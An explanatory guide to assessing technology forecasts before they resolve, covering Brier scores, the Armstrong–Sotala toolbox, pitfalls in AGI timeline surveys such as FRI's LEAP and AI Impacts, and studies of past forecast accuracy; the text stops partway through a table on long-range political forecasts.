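# How to assess the reliability of a technology forecast before its outcome is known

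## What it means to assess a forecast before the outcome is known

A technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will be able to do, when it will arrive or what will follow from it. It may give a date, a probability, or a condition and its consequence. Governments, firms and researchers act on such claims long before anyone can check them. For example, a laboratory might plan its work around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though forecasters' exact definitions differ. That laboratory cannot wait until AGI arrives to judge the forecast. A forecast's resolution is the moment that settles whether the forecast event happened, and for many technology forecasts it is decades away.

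Assessing a forecast before its outcome is known is itself a kind of forecasting. The assessor estimates how accurate the forecast will be, then decides how far to move her own probability towards it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and then reads a forecast of 60%. She stays at 20% if she thinks the forecaster knows nothing she doesn't, and moves to 60% if she trusts the forecaster completely. If her trust is partial, she can take a simple weighted average, in which a weight of one quarter on the forecast gives 30%. Most of the work in an assessment is justifying that weight.

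In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it benefits the people who use it to make decisions). The assessor is trying to judge quality. Consistency and value are separate from it, since a forecaster may publish a date she does not believe, and an accurate forecast is worth little to someone with no decision that depends on it.

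### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Forecast quality has two main components. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

The usual single measure that reflects both is the Brier score, which goes back to a US Weather Bureau paper, Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For one forecast it is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

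(*p* − *y*)²

Under squared-error scoring, a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Some papers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same formula.

Exaggeration does not pay under this score. If a forecaster believes *p* and states *q*, the score she should expect is

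*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and the last term is the penalty for stating something other than her belief. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.25, no better than a shrug.

Over many forecasts the average score splits into parts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard version:

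mean Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty here is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Three invented forecasters illustrate the other two terms, calibration and discrimination. Ann, Ben and Cleo each answer the same hundred questions, and fifty of the events happen. Ann says 50% every time. Her calibration is perfect, her discrimination is zero and she scores 0.25. Ben says 80% for fifty of the events, of which forty happen, and 20% for the other fifty, of which ten happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his discrimination lowers his score by 0.09, to 0.16. Cleo sorts the questions exactly as Ben does, but says 100% and 0%. She scores 0.20, because her overconfidence adds 0.04 to Ben's score.

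An assessor who knows that Cleo overstates can read her certainties as 80% and recover Ben's forecasts, but no similar adjustment can fix Ann's. Murphy called the calibration term "reliability", as Merkle and Hartman note, but a forecast also needs discrimination to be reliable in the everyday sense.

The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure of skill when the event is rare. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States and got 96.6% of them right. In 1884, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have got 98.2% right. Yet Finley's forecasts were informative, since a tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts (28%) but only 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado (0.9%). Had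 he stated those two frequencies as probabilities, which he could have known only afterwards, his mean Brier score would have been about 0.015, better than the 0.018 for forecasting 0% every time. Percent correct can mislead in the same way for technology forecasts, because "not this year" is right nearly every year about nearly every breakthrough.

### Why one outcome settles so little

Calibration and discrimination are properties of a set of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen. Her Brier score for that forecast is 0.49, which is poor, but even if she is perfectly calibrated, three in ten of the events she gives a 70% chance won't happen. A single outcome can prove a forecaster wrong only if she claimed to be certain.

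A single outcome provides a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Say that one forecaster gave an event 70%, another gave it 40%, and it happened. The ratio in favour of the first is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. An observer who began evenly split over which of them had the right probability should now be about 64% confident that the first did. This is only a small update, and for a technology forecast it may come twenty years too late.

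Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it takes to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. They generously assumed that each forecaster's skill is fixed and that elections are independent. They compared a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being level. She needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. If her accuracy is 55%, she needs 559 elections. Separating an ideally calibrated forecaster with 89% accuracy from a rival with 85% takes 2,588 years.

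It is tempting to answer that each election has some fifty state results, which ought to speed things up. They help less than they seem to, because a forecaster who misreads one state tends to misread the others in the same direction. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of measured accuracy, for *N* states and *T* elections, as

σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*

where σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same election. More states shrink the first term and leave the second alone. With an invented correlation of 0.2, fifty states carry about as much information as five independent results. The same arithmetic applies to a technology forecaster who was right about fifty products that all depended on computers getting cheaper. Her record is a good deal shorter than it looks.

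A timeline forecast predicts the date by which a technology will reach a stated level. It usually resolves only once, and its author may never have made another like it, so the assessor has to judge it by the claim, the reasoning behind it and the person who made it. Grimmer and colleagues accept that such evidence can rule out implausible forecasts, such as those of psychics, but they doubt that it can choose between serious ones. Their doubt is fair for election models, which mostly use similar data, but it has less force for technology forecasts, which vary much more in quality. An assessor can rule out more of these, because a claim may have no definite meaning or an argument may lack a step.

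### The Armstrong–Sotala toolbox

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) began one attempt to organise such checks for AI. Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper analysed 95 dated predictions of AI and started a "toolbox" of methods for judging predictions and helping predictors make better ones. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) developed the toolbox further and applied it to five well-known cases.

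They count any statement as a prediction if believing it changes what one expects of the future, and they sort predictions into four types. Timelines (in full, "timelines and outcome predictions") give dates for milestones, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios are conditional claims, such as that mass unemployment will follow if human-level AI arrives in a form that costs little to duplicate and operate. Plans are claims that a particular course of action would succeed, for instance that one could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The last type, issues and metastatements, covers problems with an approach and claims about the whole field, such as that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology.

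How a forecast resolves depends on its type. A timeline resolves by its stated date. A scenario resolves only if its condition comes about, and a plan only if somebody tries it. A claim of impossibility can be proven wrong at any time, but no date will prove it right, so its defenders can always say the matter is still open.

People use six methods to make predictions, whatever the type. A causal model draws a conclusion from facts about a situation and how those facts influence one another. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it; the standard example is Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The outside view groups the case with others and assumes that it will go as they did. Forecasters call such a group a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it a base rate. The remaining methods are philosophical argument,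 expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Non-experts include eminent physicists and chief executives speaking outside their own fields.

Most real forecasts mix these, which can hide what the forecast mainly depends on. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level of performance, and who uses Moore's law to estimate the date. Although this looks like a trend model, the trend supplies only the date at which computers reach that level. The claim that this level is enough for AI is the expert's own opinion, so the forecast is no more reliable than that opinion.

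The toolbox has four tools: extract a falsifiable claim, reveal the assumptions, use empirical evidence where there is any, and assess the expert judgement that remains. An argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas illustrates the first two. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a sentence that in effect states its own unprovability, and that the system cannot prove. Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, and that AI is therefore impossible. This conclusion is hard to test because it puts no limit on what a machine might do. The intuition behind it yields a much weaker claim that can be tested, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. Lucas's argument also assumes that a real program on a real computer resembles an ideal reasoner, one that has already proved everything it could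 prove, more closely than it resembles a person. He may be right, but that is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

Both tools tend to reduce how much a forecast claims. The remaining claim is more likely to be true but rules out fewer possible futures, so an assessor may trust it more and learn less from it.

The third tool, evidence, is the best but also the scarcest, since nobody can experiment on a machine that does not exist. An assessor can instead look for intermediate predictions that can be tested early. Proposals for brain simulation do well here because they include such predictions. Whatever the evidence does not cover rests on somebody's judgement. The fourth tool is to ask whether that person's field and way of working are ones in which experts become good at judging. That depends heavily on feedback, and people who forecast AGI get almost none.

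Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their toolbox would have failed in at least one case. In 1955 four researchers, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College. Ten people would spend two months working on how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and the proposal predicted a significant advance on at least one such problem. The four had direct experience of what computers could do and had broken the problem into sensible parts. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, published a combative paper that likened the field to alchemy and predicted that its optimism would fade. The Dartmouth proposal looked more reliable by every criterion in the toolbox, but Dreyfus came much nearer the truth about the following years, although he too overreached when he suggested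 that digital computers might be close to their limit.

The 2014 paper concludes that the tools give "only weak evidence". That seems right, though two cases chosen for their fame cannot show how often the tools mislead. An assessor can still estimate how much weak evidence should change their confidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of forecasts that prove accurate pass a certain check, as do 40% of those that prove inaccurate. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an assessor who was 30% confident in a forecast should be about 39% confident after it passes. A second check adds less if it mostly measures the same thing as the first, as checks for good credentials and a well-organised proposal often do.

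An assessor with limited time should begin where the forecast's method is weakest. The pairings below largely follow Armstrong and colleagues, who also found that predictions from explicit models did better than those from expert intuition alone. For the counterfactual resiliency check in the second row, the assessor asks whether a pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently.

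| Method | Where the error is likely to be | Checks it most needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | A wrong or missing cause | List the causal assumptions and test each; vary the inputs and see whether the conclusion holds |
| Non-causal model | A trend that stops | Counterfactual resiliency check; look for what keeps the trend going |
| Outside view | Cases that do not belong together | Find the reason for the grouping; try other reference classes |
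| Philosophical argument | An intuition doing the work of a premise | Extract a falsifiable claim; write out the hidden premises |
| Expert judgement | Experience without feedback | Isolate the steps that rest on judgement; look at the expert's feedback and past predictions |
| Non-expert judgement | Fame or eloquence in place of support | Judge the argument without the author's name; allow no unsupported step |

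## Establishing exactly what has been forecast

Before judging a forecast, an assessor should write down the event, the threshold for reaching it, who decides whether it has happened, the date or distribution of dates, any conditions, and the probability. She should take these from the forecaster's own question or text, because headlines and summaries often omit or change one of them. She should also note when the forecaster made the forecast, which may be long before publication.

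The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a documented record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey of the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The record for the experts' AGI forecast looks like this:

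| Item | The experts' forecast |
|---|---|
| Event | A commercially available AI system qualifies as AGI |
| Threshold | It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Who decides | The LEAP panel: more than half must agree that AGI exists |
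| Dates | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Condition | The panel reaches that verdict before 2100 |
| Probability of the condition | 80% |

Strictly speaking, the experts forecast the panel's verdict, which might come some years after the technology arrives, or before it if the panel's standard is too low.

The threshold can greatly change the answer. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Their definition was a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. It set no price limit and did not require success in every occupation. The two surveys also polled different people, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

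A precise threshold may still be the wrong one for a particular decision. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the AGI definition used on Metaculus, a forecasting website, as both too strict and too lax. The definition includes robotics, so an AI might fail to meet it despite being able to do most remote jobs. It also doesn't require long stretches of independent work, so an AI might meet it and still be unable to do most of those jobs. The date forecast on Metaculus is therefore a poor guide for a company that wants to know when AI will be able to do its office work.

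### Extracting a testable claim

Many forecasts leave out most of the six items. Sometimes careful reading is enough to recover them. Armstrong and colleagues mention a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, for which the reader must work out from the paper what would count as an Omega point. Other forecasts remain ambiguous even after careful reading. An invented example, "AI will transform radiology within ten years," could mean that hospitals will employ no radiologists by 2036, or only that some hospitals will use software to help read some scans, which they already do. It could also mean something in between, such as that by the end of 2036 software will read most chest X-rays in a named country without a doctor checking them. If the assessor can't ask the author which he meant, she should record the plausible readings and judge each one separately.

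Philosophical arguments can seem to predict nothing. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, he sits in a locked room and answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running an equivalent program would not understand anything either. He allowed that such a computer might behave exactly like a person, so nothing it did could prove him wrong.

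Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three predictions by asking what one would expect to see if Searle's intuitions were correct. Searle thought that the AI researchers of his day mistook labels for understanding. SHRDLU, an early program, could respond sensibly to "pick up a big red block", but it had no grasp of those words outside its own small world. One prediction is therefore that AI built from logic and labelled symbols, then the dominant approach, would not succeed. Another is that philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.

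The remaining prediction needs an extra premise. Suppose that two otherwise identical teams are trying to build an AI that passes the Turing test, one using ordinary programming and the other using brain-like components. The second team is more likely to succeed if only the brain-like machine can understand and if understanding is hard to fake. The first condition comes from Searle's intuition and the second is added by Armstrong and colleagues, but the prediction depends equally on both.

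They judge this last prediction too early to call and the other two correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI. That seems generous. The move supports the prediction about symbolic AI, but it doesn't show that philosophy helped anybody, and a claim that something "may help" rules out almost nothing. They also extracted these predictions in 2014, when symbolic AI had already declined. An assessor who knows how things turned out can easily find a prediction that fits, so she should write down what she thinks the forecast predicts before she looks at the evidence.

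Armstrong and colleagues' rule is to look for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, without strengthening or weakening it. They note that the first stratagems in Schopenhauer's guide to winning arguments are to stretch an opponent's claim and to narrow one's own. Lucas's argument about Gödel sentences could be stretched to "No computer will ever do useful mathematics", which is easy to refute but is not what he argued, or narrowed to "Some programs will mishandle some self-referential sentences", which hardly anyone would dispute. Armstrong and colleagues' version, about trouble with self-reference, lies between these. Lucas might reject it too, but an assessor can still use it if she presents it as her extraction and does not count its failure as a refutation of everything Lucas believed.

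Some claims that sound like forecasts predict very little once they are stated exactly. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued that there can be no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this leaves room for a program that does better than any human in any situation a human will ever encounter. The argument may be sound, but a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about whether human-level AI will arrive, even though it sounds like a prediction that it never will.

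### A dropped condition

FRI's own heading for its AGI result announced "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The experts had said something weaker. They gave 2050 as the median year *if* the panel agreed before 2100 that AGI exists, and they put the chance of that at 80%. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. In the same way, the probability is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057, some seven years later than the heading suggests.

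These figures are approximate because each is the product of two medians. Suppose three panellists give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 50% that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, they give probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, respectively, that it arrives by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. But the panellists' overall probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 35%, with a median of 35%. FRI could remove the approximation by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

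A footnote to the same post also changes the threshold. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would apply the experts' dates to a different event from the one they forecast.

Some conditions concern the world rather than the event itself, and these need different arithmetic. Sentinel, a forecasting group, published a 2026 forecast of artificial superintelligence, which it defined as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its median year was 2039, assuming no catastrophe and no slowdown, whether imposed by governments or by the developers themselves. If FRI's condition fails, there is no qualifying AGI before 2100. If Sentinel's condition fails, superintelligence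 might still arrive by 2039, so the assessor also needs a probability for that case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the condition has a 70% chance of holding and that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2039 if it doesn't. The overall probability is then

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

or 38%. A reader who leaves out the condition will overstate the forecast by 12 percentage points.

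### Two wordings, two dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has been asking AI researchers two very similar questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results for 2023. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labour", which exists when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

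A 69-year gap between the two dates is very hard to justify, because if an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that beat people at every task can also do every job. But *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the dates.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation, but they mention some differences that might matter. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence came with an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which makes it a conditional forecast. The people who forecast full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation they expected to be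 among the last to be automated, which may have brought the hardest cases to mind.

The format of the answer matters too. Some respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, and their combined forecast was 17 years, or about 2040. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their combined forecast for the same 50% chance was 34 years, or about 2057. The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups.

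AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents and gave dates of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. The gap between the two dates had narrowed to 56 years, but it was still more than ten times the five years by which the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved since 2023. The forecasts were about 21 months old when they appeared, so they do not reflect what researchers learned from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

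Reports of these surveys often lose the distinction between the questions. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* has only the earlier date in its headline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives both dates and explains the gap between them by saying that full automation requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". But both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so an assessor who relied on the review would accept a wrong explanation.

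Even "the median date" needs a definition, because different ways of calculating it can give different dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Another method is to take each respondent's own median year and find the median of those years. If three respondents put the probability by 2050 at 90%, 45% and 45%, the average is 60%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% before 2050. But two of the three have median years after 2050, so the median of the medians is also after 2050.

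The surveys are still useful for tracking how researchers' expectations change. With the wording held constant, the date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 and then 2042, and the date for full automation went from 2164 to 2116 and then 2098, so expectations clearly moved earlier. The surveys are much weaker evidence for any particular year, and an assessor who quotes the date for one milestone should also quote the date for the other.

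### A vote share reported as a probability

FRI's 2025 report on LEAP contained a subtler mistake, presenting a predicted share of panellists as the probability of an event. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and FRI reported that the experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

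Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, her chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it is not 55%.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal developed the objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). A forecaster could be estimating the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, or the percentage of panellists who will choose "rapid". FRI asked for the percentage of panellists, but described the answers in a footnote as a probability about the panel's choice and reported them in the main text as the probability of rapid progress.

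The answers differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is not. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

which is well above her 23% for rapid progress itself.

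Her best answer for the percentage of panellists also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose she expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. If FRI scores her by squared error, as titotal says it does, her best answer is the probability-weighted average, again about 36%. If FRI used absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 20%.

The reported figure would have been right in one special case. If a panellist expects the whole panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens, and nobody to see it when it doesn't, she expects the share to be either 100% or 0%. The answer that minimises her expected squared error is then exactly her probability of rapid progress. Bouchard reasoned differently about a similar case, in which people are asked what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. In Bouchard's view, someone who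 thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%. That is the most likely share, but answering 51% would minimise expected squared error. Plenty of people would answer a survey in Bouchard's way, and we can't tell from the published averages how many did.

Some panellists probably answered a different question from the one asked. The scenarios and instructions ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread the question. Bouchard also argued that the scenarios may have pushed answers towards faster progress. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and there was no option with less progress. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

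FRI corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI had asked the question in this unusual form because a vote in 2030 would let it score and reward predictions of what other panellists will say. Ezra Karger of FRI argued that the error has no large effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. This is a fair point, as titotal acknowledged, since the mistake concerned one question out of 18. But anyone who had cited the 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress lost that evidence entirely, because the figure doesn't measure how likely they think rapid progress is. titotal proposes asking panellists directly for the probability of each scenario, and asking about the panel's verdict separately.

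### The most likely year and the median year

When a forecaster names a single year, they may mean the most likely year or the median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. These are the same if the probability distribution is symmetric with a single peak, but timeline forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, so the two usually differ.

In FRI's AGI forecast, for example, the experts' median year is 2050, on condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The 25% point is 2039 and the 75% point is 2065. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail on one side, roughly fits these three figures if it starts in 2026. It peaks in about 2038, so that is the most likely year. On this curve, AGI has only about a 3% chance of arriving in that year and about a 21% chance of arriving by the end of it. The second figure falls to about 17% after including the 80% probability that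 AGI arrives before 2100. Two newspapers could correctly report 2038 and 2050 from the same forecast, and readers would think the experts disagreed by 12 years.

The choice between the most likely value and an average also affects how much a forecast seems to have changed, because a small shift in belief can change which value is most likely. FRI asked its panel in 2025 and again in 2026 to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. Among experts who answered both times, the share whose most likely rating was level 8, "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%, while their mean expected rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

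If a forecaster gives a year without saying what it represents, the assessor should ask for the probability that the technology will arrive by each of two or three dates. If she can't ask, she should not assume that the year is a median, with a 50% chance of arrival by then.

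## What past technology forecasts show about accuracy

Once the assessor knows exactly what a forecast claims, she can make a starting estimate of its accuracy from the record of similar forecasts. She notes its time horizon, field and method, finds a study that graded forecasts of that kind, and starts from the share that came true. She should do this before studying the argument, because a persuasive argument makes it tempting to compare the forecast only with past successes. She then adjusts her estimate as she learns about the argument and the forecaster.

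Published success rates for technology forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 76%. The studies graded different forecasts by different rules, so the assessor has to check what each study counted as correct.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, with the top grade reserved for remarkable predictions that had come true. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of at least "Okay", the second-best grade, and were counted as accurate. The experts gave high ratings to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts received at home,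 and low ratings to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright attributes the difference to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost already under way in computing and communication in 1967, and he advises forecasters to look for such trends today.

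Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The innovations on the main list should therefore all have been above 83%. If Kahn and Wiener had given each innovation on the main list a 90% chance, their mean Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each a 50% chance.

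This reading may be too harsh, since the book also denies trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. It is also hard to say how difficult the hundred forecasts were. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were, so there is no baseline to compare the 45% with.

### The effect of horizon and method

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether a forecast's accuracy depended on its method, its horizon (the number of years it looks ahead) or any of seven other attributes. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. The research began as work for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that quantitative trend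 methods predicted timing better than opinion.

Fye and colleagues studied forecasts that each named a year, and counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of that year. A ten-year forecast for 2036, for example, would succeed if the event happened between 2033 and 2039. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer horizons did, even though the rule gave distant forecasts a wider window. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their figures don't cover a forecast like the LEAP experts' median date for AGI, which was 24 years away.

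Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure for accuracy from forecasts that looked even further ahead. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, computing, communication and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons with physical effects, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

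Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from the grading rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had fully tested it, put it on sale or put it into even experimental use. Suppose a forecast made in 2000 said a technology would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 2008. The forecast is correct under Kott and Perconti's rule but wrong under Fye and colleagues', which requires a date between 2014 and 2026. If the technology appeared in 2024, the verdicts would be reversed.

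Kott and Perconti's results depend on the scoring rule. Their 81 statements scored 76% on average, but 81% were correct if a score of one half was enough, and 89% if the technology only had to be a promising direction for research. The 76% also doesn't measure the accuracy of the original forecasts, because Kott and Perconti removed caveats. A statement that something was possible if research went well became a statement that it would happen. They also didn't count technologies that appeared without being forecast, so an army that relied on these forecasts might still have been surprised, however many of them came true.

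All three studies found that forecasts about computing did better than most. Fye and colleagues found this for computers and for autonomous and robotic technologies, but could not explain it from their data. Many of these forecasts may have succeeded for the same reason, that the cost of computing fell steadily. A new forecast about computing therefore deserves the same high starting estimate only if a similar fall in cost is likely to continue.

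There is less evidence that specific forecasts are more accurate. They are easier to grade. Albright's judges agreed most about plainly worded items and least about items such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". But a specific forecast has more ways to be wrong, so a date and a measurable threshold are not signs that it will come true.

### Whether errors run early or late

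Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Kahn and Wiener's errors were mostly in expecting innovations too early. More than half of the innovations they forecast had not arrived by 2000, so they were too early when judged against that date. The economist John Kay observes that somebody in 1966 who projected the pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred. Electronics was the exception, where the same method would have underestimated progress.

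Studies that measure forecast errors only for events that have already happened can underestimate how late technologies arrive compared with their forecasts. If someone predicted fusion power by 2000 and it still hasn't arrived, we don't yet know how many years too early the forecast was. Leaving out such cases removes many of the most optimistic forecasts. An assessor therefore has good reason to suspect that forecasts of novel technologies tend to be too early, but not enough evidence to move every forecast later by a fixed number of years.

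### How skill fades with distance

The best test of how skill changes with horizon comes from political forecasting. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analysed probabilities that 13 forecasters gave in 1988 and 34 gave in 1997. The forecasters judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely various borders were to change, including by secession. Unlike the technology studies, this one has probabilities stated in advance, the same questions at several horizons and a baseline.

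The baseline forecast assigns each event a probability equal to how often events of that kind turned out to happen. Nobody could have known those frequencies at the time, so the baseline is a demanding standard. The table shows mean Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Topic and source | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
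| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

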